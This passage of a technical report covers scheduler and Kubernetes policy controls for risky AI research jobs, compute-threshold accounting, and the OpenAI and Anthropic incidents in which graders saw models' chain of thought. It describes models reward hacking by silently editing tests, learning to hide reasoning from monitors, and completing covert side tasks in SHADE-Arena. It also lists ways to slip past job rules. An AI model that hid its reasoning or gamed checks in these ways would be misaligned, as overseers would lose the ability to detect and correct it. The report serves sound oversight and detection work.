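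Slurm alone cannot fully enforce either version. A researcher could have the new model write training code through an internal chat or programming tool, then submit a job that uses the code to train an older model. The job request would mention only the older model. The service that answers requests to the new model would also have to apply the waiting period, and the purpose of those requests would be just as uncertain.

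Critics mainly dispute the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days per model generation is far too short, because it would add only 84 days even if six more generations separated today's AI from one that nobody could stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants legislation to require would delay it by about two months. In a scheduler, these proposals differ by only one number in the policy file, and all of them depend on the same uncertain information about purpose.

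### From GPU-hours to FLOP

To compare a job with a legal threshold, a scheduler has to convert GPU-hours into FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same calculation as the earlier estimate for the bug-fixing job:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the result in FLOP, N the number of GPUs, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the share of that peak that the job achieves. For an H100, the Commission uses a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second, or 989 × 10^12. The 512-GPU job runs for 72 hours, which is 259,200 seconds. If it reaches 40% of peak speed, the result is

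512 × 259,200 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

About 190 such runs would reach 10^25 FLOP. The invented cap of 20,000 GPU-hours equals about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 350 times less than 10^25. A legal threshold therefore does little to help a developer choose a limit for individual jobs.

Nobody knows U exactly before a job runs. The Commission's H100 example assumes 50%, which would raise this job to 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP and cut the number of runs needed to about 150. That difference is within the guidelines, which allow any estimate the developer believes is within 30%. Numerical precision can cause a larger error. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. A script that knows only the type and number of GPUs could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

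Experiment tooling can check the result with a different formula. For many large language models, training takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, reasonably close to the estimate for the 512-GPU job. If the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, someone should find out why. The reason may be innocent, particularly in reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts also takes computation.

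The first estimate, which is based on the time limit, is also too high for any job that finishes early. A well-designed system would reserve the full amount at submission and replace it with measured use when the job ends. Without the reservation, five jobs submitted in the same minute could each appear to fit a budget that has room for only one.

### Adding up related jobs

A cap on each job does not limit a project's total compute. Researchers can split one piece of work into several jobs, often for ordinary reasons such as time limits. Suppose a project has an exception that permits jobs of up to 512 H100s for 72 hours, and it trains a model in six successive stages of that size. Every stage passes the check, but together they use 221,184 GPU-hours.

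Accounting by project catches this. Slurm can limit the total processor time that an account uses across its jobs, although a site may configure it so that past use fades from the total. That works better for sharing a cluster fairly than for enforcing a safety limit, because the effects of last year's training remain in the model. A developer could instead keep a permanent total outside Slurm and regularly copy each project's remaining allowance into a small local file, which the hook can read without a slow database query.

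The developer needs to record each model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which it descends, because project totals do not show how much training a model has received, especially if it passes from one team to another. A new checkpoint's total is its parent's total plus the compute used by the job that produced it and any compute used to generate private training data.

Suppose a base model has already received 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the six stages run in sequence, the fifth brings the total to about 9.96 × 10^24 and the sixth takes it just past the 10^25 threshold. The sixth job looks the same as the first, so only a check of its ancestry can show that it crosses. If six researchers instead fine-tune separate copies of the base model, the project uses the same amount of compute, but each copy ends at about 9.75 × 10^24 and none crosses the threshold.

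Lineage records depend on accurate links between checkpoints. If a researcher copied weights into a personal folder and loaded them from there, the next job would appear to start from scratch. The system that stores weights can prevent some of this by releasing them only to registered jobs and recording the link itself. Training on another company's cluster will still be missing unless someone adds the records for it.

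The developer also needs to know whether any computation is missing from its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem between states, and separates checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate from checking that there are no large undeclared ones. Inside a company, the second check can be fairly simple arithmetic. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs supplies 240,000 GPU-hours a day. If job records account for 210,000 and monitoring shows that GPUs were idle for another 20,000, the remaining 10,000 need an explanation. Perhaps someone bypassed Slurm by logging in to the machines directly.

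### How legal thresholds count training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although it can contest the presumption. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run (the long first stage of training on large amounts of data) as part of the same model's life, so the developer's later fine-tuning adds to the same total.

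California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, equal to about 1,900 of the 512-GPU runs. It also counts compute cumulatively, adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes.

The European guidelines go into more detail about which computation counts. A developer could use them as a starting point for its own records, but some exclusions that make sense in law would leave gaps in a system for managing research risk:

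| Computation | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 FLOP | Possible treatment in a developer's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes | Add to the model's lineage |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes | Add to the lineage of the model that trains on it |
| Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | No | Add to the project's total |
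| Exploratory research that improves models only through what people learn from it | No | Add to the project's total |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | No | Record a link between the two models |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | No | Record a link to every model it scored |

The exclusion of exploratory research matters most for a job scheduler. A developer could run thousands of experiments on its cluster without adding to a model's legal compute total, as long as only the knowledge people gained from them carried over. Some of those experiments could still be dangerous while they ran. The exclusion for larger "teacher" models has a different weakness, because a smaller model can learn its teacher's faults along with its abilities. Linking the two models in the lineage record would let staff trace such a fault even though the teacher's compute does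 not count toward the total.

The European rules treat modification by another company differently. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the company generally takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 190 of the 512-GPU runs, to meet this test. If the original developer did just one of those runs, all 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP would count towards its model's total. A lineage record therefore needs to show who carried out each stage as well as how much computation it used.

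The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. If the first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they must keep tracking computation throughout the model's life. Since the true figure may be 30% higher than the estimate, the scheduler could reasonably alert the team that handles notifications when the lineage total reaches about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The same script could hold any further training job on that model until someone has recalculated the total from measured use.

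## Kubernetes: rules that warn, block or hold a job

In Slurm, all of a site's risk rules share one script. Kubernetes lets a developer write each rule separately, choose which projects it covers, and test it on live jobs before it blocks any. However, this system is more complex, and if it fails, it can either let jobs through unchecked or stop the whole cluster from accepting work.

### From request to stored job

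Requests to create or change something on a Kubernetes cluster go to the API server, the program that keeps the record of what should be running. When a researcher submits the bug-fixing job, the server first checks who the researcher is and whether that account may create jobs. According to Kubernetes' overview, admission control then runs in two phases. Mutating checks run first and can change the request, for example by filling in a blank setting. Validating checks then accept or refuse the result. A refusal in either phase ends the request, and the researcher gets an error. If every check passes, the server stores the job, and other programs start its pods (groups of containers that run together on one machine).

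A risk rule should run in the validating phase. If it ran in the earlier mutating phase, another check could give the job network access after the rule had approved it. The mutating phase is useful for collecting facts. For example, a check could look up the job's model in the developer's registry and record whether the model still has its safeguards, so nobody has to rely on the researcher's memory.

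A later check may refuse a job that has passed an earlier one, so any check that deducts GPU-hours from a project's budget needs a companion program to return them if the job never starts. Admission control also covers requests to connect to a running pod, so a rule can refuse an interactive session inside a restricted job, which Slurm's hook cannot do.

Sites can add their own rules through a webhook, in which the API server sends each request to a separate program and waits for its answer. The default wait is 10 seconds and the maximum is 30, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. That is enough time for a database query but not for a person to read the request.

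### Templates, constraints and the alternatives

Gatekeeper is a policy engine for Kubernetes that runs on Open Policy Agent. It splits a rule into a template, which contains the logic, and a constraint, which supplies the values and sets where the rule applies. In an example from Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper*, the template compares an object's labels with a required list and rejects the object if any are missing. One constraint uses the template to require the label "hr" on every namespace (a named division of the cluster, such as one team's project), and another requires "finance". A safety team could use the same template to require a risk tag on every job by writing only a few lines of settings.

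Gatekeeper's logic is written in Rego, a language made for such rules. Kyverno, another policy engine, uses either YAML, a common format for settings files, or short conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL). Kubernetes also has a built-in option, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which evaluates CEL inside the API server, so it doesn't need to call a separate program. In an example from Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, one rule limits an application to 3 copies in a test environment and 100 elsewhere. The team that runs the infrastructure for GOV.UK, the British government's website, tried Kyverno and Gatekeeper and found that both met its needs. In *Use OPA Gatekeeper* (2026), the team says it chose Gatekeeper partly because Rego is easy to test and some of its engineers already knew the tool. A month later, in *Use of admission policy* (2026), it said the built-in option was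 faster and simpler, but kept Gatekeeper so that engineers would have fewer languages to learn. An AI developer could reasonably choose on similar grounds, since all three can express the rule below.

### One rule in audit, warn and deny modes

Many safety experiments use a model without its usual safeguards, and many ordinary jobs give a model tools or an internet connection. A job that combines all three deserves more attention, because the model may be willing to do harm and has the means to do it outside the experiment. In plain logic:

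```
APPLIES TO: every new or changed job

if the model's safeguards are removed or unknown
and the job's list of tools names at least one tool or is blank
and outbound network access is open or unspecified:
    flag: "Model without safeguards has tools and an open network.
           Close the network or request an exception."
```

Missing values count as risky in all three conditions, so a researcher can't avoid the rule by leaving a field blank. The experiment tooling has to copy the list of tools into every job request, and enter "none" for a job without any, because the rule treats a job with a blank list as if it had tools.

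In audit mode, which Gatekeeper calls "dryrun", a job that breaks a rule still starts normally, and the system records the violation. Suppose a rule runs this way over 4,000 jobs and flags 60. Staff find that 41 came from one evaluation template that leaves the network open unnecessarily, 13 gave the model only a calculator, and 6 were tests that needed the internet. The team can fix the template and exempt the calculator before any researcher hears of the rule. If the rule had blocked jobs from the start, most of the complaints would have come from people using the template, who had never chosen its network setting.

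If the rule flags nothing, the tooling may be copying the wrong values into the fields. Submitting a harmless job with all three settings would show whether it is.

Warn mode also lets the job start, but the researcher immediately gets a message with the reason, as Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations* explains. This tests whether people understand the message and can act on it. The number of jobs that still trigger the warning after a few weeks roughly predicts how many exceptions staff will have to review. If warnings suddenly drop, researchers may have closed the network, or they may have started entering "none" for models that still have tools.

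In deny mode, the server refuses the job. The first refusals often reveal automated systems that submit jobs overnight and whose warnings nobody was reading. A developer can find some of these earlier, because Gatekeeper can use the same constraint to reject a configuration in tests before submission and only warn about it at the cluster.

Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends testing new rules in dryrun or warn mode before enforcing them, but rules can be left in those modes indefinitely. In cloudoperators' *OPA Gatekeeper Config*, a ready-made catalogue, every rule starts in dryrun and blocks nothing until someone changes the setting. That is a sensible default for rules that will run on other people's clusters, but a developer could install the catalogue and wrongly assume that the cluster was protected. Each rule needs an owner and a date for deciding whether to enforce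 it.

A long trial is also risky when the harm would be permanent, because every job the rule would have stopped still runs. It would be safer to test the rule above on last month's stored requests, run it in warn mode for a few days while someone watches the flags, and then start holding jobs.

In Gatekeeper, "audit" also means a periodic scan of everything already in the cluster. The scan can find a job that started before the rule existed, but a short job may start, finish and disappear between scans. An optional Gatekeeper setting logs each violation at submission, whichever mode the rule is in.

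### Holding a job until someone releases it

A webhook has to respond within 30 seconds, so a job that needs a person's approval has to enter the cluster without starting. Kubernetes jobs have a "suspend" field for this. If the field is true when the server stores the job, no pods start until someone changes it to false. A mutating check could set the field to true on every job that matches the rule.

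The same field can stop a running job. Suspending a job shuts down its pods after a grace period and does not count them as failures (Kubernetes, 2021). A training program that saves a checkpoint during that period loses little work.

Releasing a held job takes one short command, so the developer has to control who can use it. *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes design proposal for the feature, notes that administrators may want to restrict who can set or change the field that holds a job. GOV.UK's team was building a system in which a second person approves each job, and it adopted Gatekeeper to stop malicious users from approving their own. A rule can compare the account that sends the approval with the account that submitted the job. The submitter's name has to come from the API server, since anyone could type a colleague's name into a label. Gatekeeper can't copy the name from the server's record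 into the job, and GOV.UK's team lists this as one of the few tasks for which it would need Kubernetes' built-in policies.

An approver also needs to know that the job won't change after approval. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) has by default let users edit a suspended job's resources. This helps when a cluster is short of GPUs, but someone could get approval for 8 GPUs and then raise the request to 512. As in Slurm, the rule has to cover changes too, and any change to an approved job should cancel the approval.

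Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, holds jobs in a more organised way. It first reserves part of a team's quota for the job, then waits for admission checks. Each check is pending, ready, retry or rejected, and Kueue starts the job once all of them are ready. Some checks are built in, and Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller* describes how a site can write others. A safety check could stay pending until an approver responds, then record the decision, the time and a short explanation.

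A slow approver would tie up the reserved quota. If a 64-GPU job waits from 5 p.m. until 9 a.m., its team may lose 1,024 GPU-hours. The check can avoid this by switching its state to Retry, which releases the quota and puts the job back in the queue after a delay. According to Kueue's *Admission Check*, switching to Retry or Rejected also removes a running job, so an approver can withdraw permission during a run. A rejected job stays inactive until someone reactivates it.

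### Exceptions that expire

Six of the 60 flagged jobs needed the internet, so the rule needs a way to let such jobs through. Kubernetes supports several, and some are easy to abuse. One built-in check lets users attach a note to a job with a ticket number and a request to "break glass", or override the policy in an emergency. Kubernetes doesn't verify the note, so the program that receives it has to confirm that the ticket exists and that someone approved it. A site can also set a webhook to skip jobs with a particular label, but anyone who can add the label can escape the rule. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that Gatekeeper can exempt whole namespaces by label and, for this reason, runs a separate webhook to control who may add that label.

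It is safer to tie the exemption to a permission. In an example from Kubernetes, the API server checks whether the user has permission to break glass for a particular webhook and, if so, doesn't call it. The weakness is that the webhook never receives the request and so can't log it. For research rules, it would be better to evaluate every job, record that it matched, and then look for an exception. The record might look like this:

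```
EXCEPTION 31
  rule:      safeguards removed + tools + open network
  project:   cyber-evals
  permits:   up to 16 GPUs, connections to two listed addresses
  reason:    test of hacking ability before release
  approver:  named safety lead, who did not submit the request
  expires:   14 days after approval
```

None of these Kubernetes mechanisms gives an exemption an end date, so the developer has to build the expiry. A small program could delete expired records every hour, after which the rule would again refuse the project's jobs. But admission control acts only on requests, so a job that starts on the fourteenth day with a one-week time limit would still run until the twenty-first. To prevent this, the rule could refuse any job whose time limit goes past the expiry date, or a Kueue check could switch to rejected on that date and remove the job.

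### When the policy engine fails

The site decides in advance what the API server does if a webhook crashes, loses its connection or takes too long to answer. The server can accept the job unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Kubernetes fails closed by default, but Gatekeeper sets its main webhook to fail open because its developers can't know how reliable each cluster is. They rely on the periodic scan to find violations the webhook missed.

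Suppose a cluster receives 300 jobs an hour and the engine is down for 20 minutes. If it fails open, 100 jobs start unchecked. In the earlier trial, 6 jobs in 4,000 combined all three settings for a real reason, so the chance that the 100 include at least one such job is roughly one in seven. The next scan would find it if it were still running, but by then the model would already have had tools and an open network. If the engine fails closed, 100 researchers have to resubmit a job a few minutes later.

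Failing closed looks much better on those numbers, but it can disable the cluster. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a deadlock that starts when someone deletes every machine in a cluster, including those that run Gatekeeper. Adding a new machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run without a machine. Even in a smaller outage, a training run that loses a machine can't start a replacement pod if the rule covers pods as well as jobs.

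An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting the webhook's configuration, which Kubernetes does not let webhooks control. Deleting it also switches off every rule, so few people should be able to do this, and each deletion should alert the safety team. A developer can reduce the risk of deadlock by making the webhook fail closed only for research jobs and ignore requests about machines. Gatekeeper's developers caution that it is hard to be sure every critical part is exempt, because the dependencies are not always obvious. Built-in policies avoid the problem of an unreachable webhook, but a badly written condition can still cause an error.

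Outages are easy to miss when the engine fails open. Kubernetes counts the requests that webhooks reject, separating rejections under a rule from those caused by a failure, but this count excludes failures that let jobs through. A developer could detect these outages by submitting a forbidden test job every few minutes and raising an alarm if the cluster accepts it.

### What existing GPU rules protect

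NVIDIA builds Kyverno into several of its products. Nirmata's *How Kyverno Strengthens Security, Compliance, and Reliability Across NVIDIA AI Platforms* (2026) describes these uses and suggests others. Nirmata created Kyverno and sells services around it, so its suggestions are partly advertising, but they show what platform engineers expect such rules to do.

| Rule | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
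| Check network and multi-machine settings before a training job starts | In use in NVIDIA's DGX Cloud and NeMo | Reliability |
| Restrict containers that have privileged access to their machine | In use in NVIDIA's Mission Control | Security |
| Keep H100 GPUs out of development projects, or limit GPUs per training job | Suggested by Nirmata | Cost |
| Block interactive sessions on GPU machines | Suggested by Nirmata | Security |
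| Require approved model sources and classification labels on datasets | Suggested by Nirmata | Compliance |

The last row comes closest to covering research risk. A label that marks a dataset as confidential could also mark one as dangerous biology, and a rule could then restrict which models train on it. The rules in use at NVIDIA would allow the job in the earlier example if its network settings were correct and its containers had no special privileges.

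In March 2026, Gabani (2026) proposed adding rules for AI and GPU workloads to Gatekeeper's public library, in both Rego and CEL. A shared library saves work on rules that every cluster needs, such as hardware limits. It is less likely to include rules about removed safeguards or RL environments, because Kubernetes has no standard field for either and each developer would have to define its own.

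Open-source projects show a similar pattern. For *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for projects using any of nine policy-as-code tools and kept 399 after removing inactive and little-known ones. Only six were for running machine-learning systems and one was an AI research project, while 37% were tutorials, demonstrations or other documentation. The researchers then had a language model sort a sample of 373 policy files into five categories, none of which was research risk, and checked its answers themselves. About 65% of the policies concerned security and 21% concerned compliance with standards or company rules.

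The study covers only public code, so it can't show what AI developers do privately, and the researchers caution against applying its results to companies. It does suggest that a developer has few public examples to copy and will have to start from its own written policies.

### From a written policy to a condition

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, tested whether language models could do this translation. Their system finds passages that contain an obligation, turns each into a structured rule with conditions and exceptions, and judges whether a test could show that someone had complied. It produced 427 distinct rules and rated 58.8% of them testable. The testable share was 86% for the US health privacy rule, 75% for Microsoft's internal AI standard, 44% for an AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 33% for the EU AI Act articles they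 used.

The researchers compared the results with rules that people had extracted from the same documents. The system was fairly good at finding the right passages, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed passages and false finds. It was much worse at filling in the rules, which had an average similarity to the human versions of between 0.24 and 0.30 out of 1. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, since another language model scored much of the similarity. Even so, a rule with the right topic but the wrong exception could block harmless jobs or let dangerous ones through.

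In a separate trial, the researchers gave an AI assistant three of the health privacy rules and tested it on 60 prompts. Violations fell from 34% to 5%. This shows that translated rules can work, but the researchers had chosen rules that could be tested from the assistant's inputs and outputs.

The system's typical errors included dropping qualifiers, misreading nested exceptions and confusing "may", "should" and "shall". The experiment compared two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a better model can't find a threshold that the policy never stated. Two trained readers also had trouble, agreeing less often about which hazard a rule addressed than about whether a passage contained a rule.

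Suppose a developer's policy requires approval for "experiments that pose a significant risk". An engineer might implement this with the rule about safeguards, tools and network access. A person applying the policy would consider how likely harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it, but the rule checks only three settings. It would flag a model that can only look up the weather, and it would pass a job that trains a model to write computer viruses on a closed network. It also turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, so a job that barely matches gets the same treatment as the most dangerous one on the cluster.

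Turning a written rule into an automated check can also change how researchers behave. A researcher who reads "significant risk" has to think about the experiment, but may take a passed check to mean that the developer considers the job safe. The message after a pass should therefore say "no rule matched" and include a link to request a review anyway.

The narrower condition does help the developer, because two reviewers who may disagree for months about what "significant" means can still look at the 60 flagged jobs and decide which ones should have needed approval. Their answers can improve both the rule and the written policy. The policy should stay in force alongside the code, with each rule linked to the sentence it implements, so that staff can see which sentences have no rule. For those sentences, Datla and colleagues' format includes another kind of evidence, a signed statement from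 a person. Software could require a job's owner to attach a short statement of why they believe the risk is acceptable, but a person would have to judge it.

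## Chain-of-thought grading at OpenAI and Anthropic: detecting a forbidden training setup

Some safety rules can be written as code with very little loss of meaning. One is that no grader should score a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because scoring it may teach the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic each broke this rule by accident while training several models, and both disclosed it in 2026.

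### How a grader can teach a model to hide its reasoning

In the bug-fixing job described earlier, the model might write in its chain of thought that it can't find the bug and will change the test so that the broken code passes. A grader that reads only the finished code may give this attempt a high score, but anyone who reads the reasoning can catch the cheating. If the grader reads the reasoning too, it will probably give a low score, and training then makes everything in the attempt less likely, including the sentence that revealed the plan. The model can raise its score by fixing bugs honestly, or by changing tests without writing about it. If it learns to cheat silently, the developer loses the easiest way to detect it.

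This can happen even if nobody designed the grader to look for cheating. A language model that grades each attempt on overall quality will tend to give a lower score to one that contains a stated plan to cheat.

Reasoning text is imperfect evidence even when no grader has read it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that models often leave important information out of their reasoning. Anthropic relies on the narrower claim that the model can't do long step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing it down. Monitors that read this text are still useful for warning of problems, and developers want to keep them working.

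### A question about which text goes where

To apply the rule, nobody has to know the purpose of an experiment, estimate how much harm it could do or trust a risk tag. The only question is which text reaches which scoring program. A model's output usually arrives in separate fields for its reasoning, its actions and its answer, and a piece of code assembles the grader's input from them:

```
allowed:    score = grader(task, answer, changed_files)
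forbidden:  score = grader(task, whole_transcript)
```

The forbidden line is easy to write by mistake. The whole transcript is already in memory, and an engineer who wants to give the grader the model's actions may pass all of it without considering that it includes the reasoning. The job then runs normally and produces sensible scores.

The main difficulty is finding every such line, since a large developer has many of them. Different teams write RL environments, and each may assemble its grader's input differently.

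### What OpenAI's scan found

OpenAI found its violations by building a system that automatically detects chain-of-thought grading and running it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The scan showed that during some of the training of recent models, language models acting as graders had read the chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's disclosure before publication.

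*OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news post on the community site Skool, dates the disclosure to May 7, 2026. It lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

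OpenAI then tested whether the grading had done any damage. It compared the affected grader with "blind" graders that were not given the reasoning. The affected grader agreed with the blind graders about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other, so access to the reasoning had no obvious effect on the scores.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues developed this measure at OpenAI in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

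Finally, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought in several experiments to see how much grading it would take to change a model's reasoning. In all but one of these experiments, it graded more samples than it had while training any released model, and the amounts tested did not change the properties OpenAI measured.

OpenAI fixed the affected reward code and expanded its detection system. In a post on X the day after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was also working on real-time detection, safeguards against accidental grading, stress tests of monitorability, and internal checks to catch such problems before deployment.

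### How much the tests can rule out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects that would be too small or too specific for the tests to find.

If two blind graders disagree on 3% of attempts, for example, a comparison between them can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores. Even an effect that small could matter because training runs are very large. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of the run was affected and seeing the reasoning had a 1% influence, that would be equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of training on the reasoning. This could exceed the amount in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the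 real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. In the reviewer's example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those. This would involve 15 trajectories per million (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed these or other worrying statements.

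Even in that case, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action if it attempted one. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad aims, which its developer could have used to correct the model or avoid training others on its outputs. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading provide little evidence about this, because they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Training may affect rare admissions at a different speed, and Redwood Research wants OpenAI to test them directly.

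OpenAI added information to its post after the reviewer complained that important facts were missing. The reviewer still thought the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI also asked Apollo Research and METR for independent reviews.

For a job-level rule, it is far easier to establish that a grader was exposed to a model's reasoning than that the exposure did harm. A search of the grader's input can show that it contained the reasoning. Finding evidence that this did no harm took a repeated training run and several experiments, and some doubt remained.

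### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, in the April update on Mythos Preview, that a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's RL episodes (attempts that count towards training). The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

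Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. A scheduler could not have caught the Opus 4 case, because there was no settled rule to enforce.

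By August 2026, Anthropic had found more. thezvi quotes the company's estimates of how many training episodes were affected, which are lower bounds:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, perhaps because the August estimate covers only episodes that Anthropic used for training. More worryingly, Anthropic admitted that it had several times believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more.

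Showing a grader the model's reasoning does not always affect the score. Reward code that receives the whole transcript but only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right number will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. But Anthropic says the graders that received the reasoning included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them, and the reasoning could easily affect those scores.

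The evidence of damage is stronger for Mythos Preview than for OpenAI's models. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor this model's reasoning, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, which could explain some of the higher success rate. Repeating part of the training without the leak, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would help separate the effect of the leak from that of greater capability.

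In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in the wording of its reasoning in mathematics, but a model can still leave something out of reasoning that it writes plainly.

### Redwood Research's criticism of the process

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. It guessed that many groups were building RL environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimated that someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

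Its simplest suggestion was to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are exposed, 100 random examples will include at least one of them in all but about one in 4,000 tries. They would have at most a 1% chance of including the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Since the fault is usually in an environment's code, testing every environment a few times would be more effective than sampling at random from all episodes. This would find a faulty environment even if it supplied only a tiny share of the training.

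The criticism is persuasive on cost, but Redwood Research also concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought for its safety claims and was probably more careful about what it did rely on. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning away from graders, but OpenAI's scan then showed that it had not. Outsiders had judged the process partly by how openly OpenAI's models described their misbehaviour, which was a poor guide to what the reward code was doing.

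Anthropic has since begun hiding reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires to the graders, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog yage.ai. Webull, an investment platform, reports that the new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes. That is more than 25 times lower than the figure for Mythos 5, but would still allow almost 10,000 exposed episodes in a run of ten million.

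Outside checks of Anthropic's account have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The list of leaks is in a different chapter from the one they reviewed. A reviewer would need access to the reward code or its records to confirm the percentages.

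### Testing the scoring path before launch

A developer could turn the rule into a test that plants a random marker in the reasoning of a sample attempt, runs the normal scoring code, and looks for the marker wherever something produces a score:

```
for each RL environment in the job:
    reasoning = a new random marker
    answer    = an ordinary answer with no marker
    run the complete scoring path

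    if any grader or preference model received the marker:
        refuse: "This environment sends reasoning to a grader."
```

The test has to run the real code because the configuration does not show what shared functions pass to the grader. This makes the test too slow for Slurm's submission hook, so it is better to run it when an engineer adds or changes an environment. The system can then store the result with a fingerprint of the environment, the grader and the shared code between them. Any change to any of this code would invalidate the result, and the hook only has to confirm that each environment in the job has a valid passing result.

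A marker disappears if some component summarises the attempt before the grader sees it. Redwood Research describes a test that can detect this by changing only the reasoning in real attempts and checking whether the reward changes. A language-model grader may score the same text slightly differently each time, so the developer also has to score unchanged attempts repeatedly to measure the normal variation.

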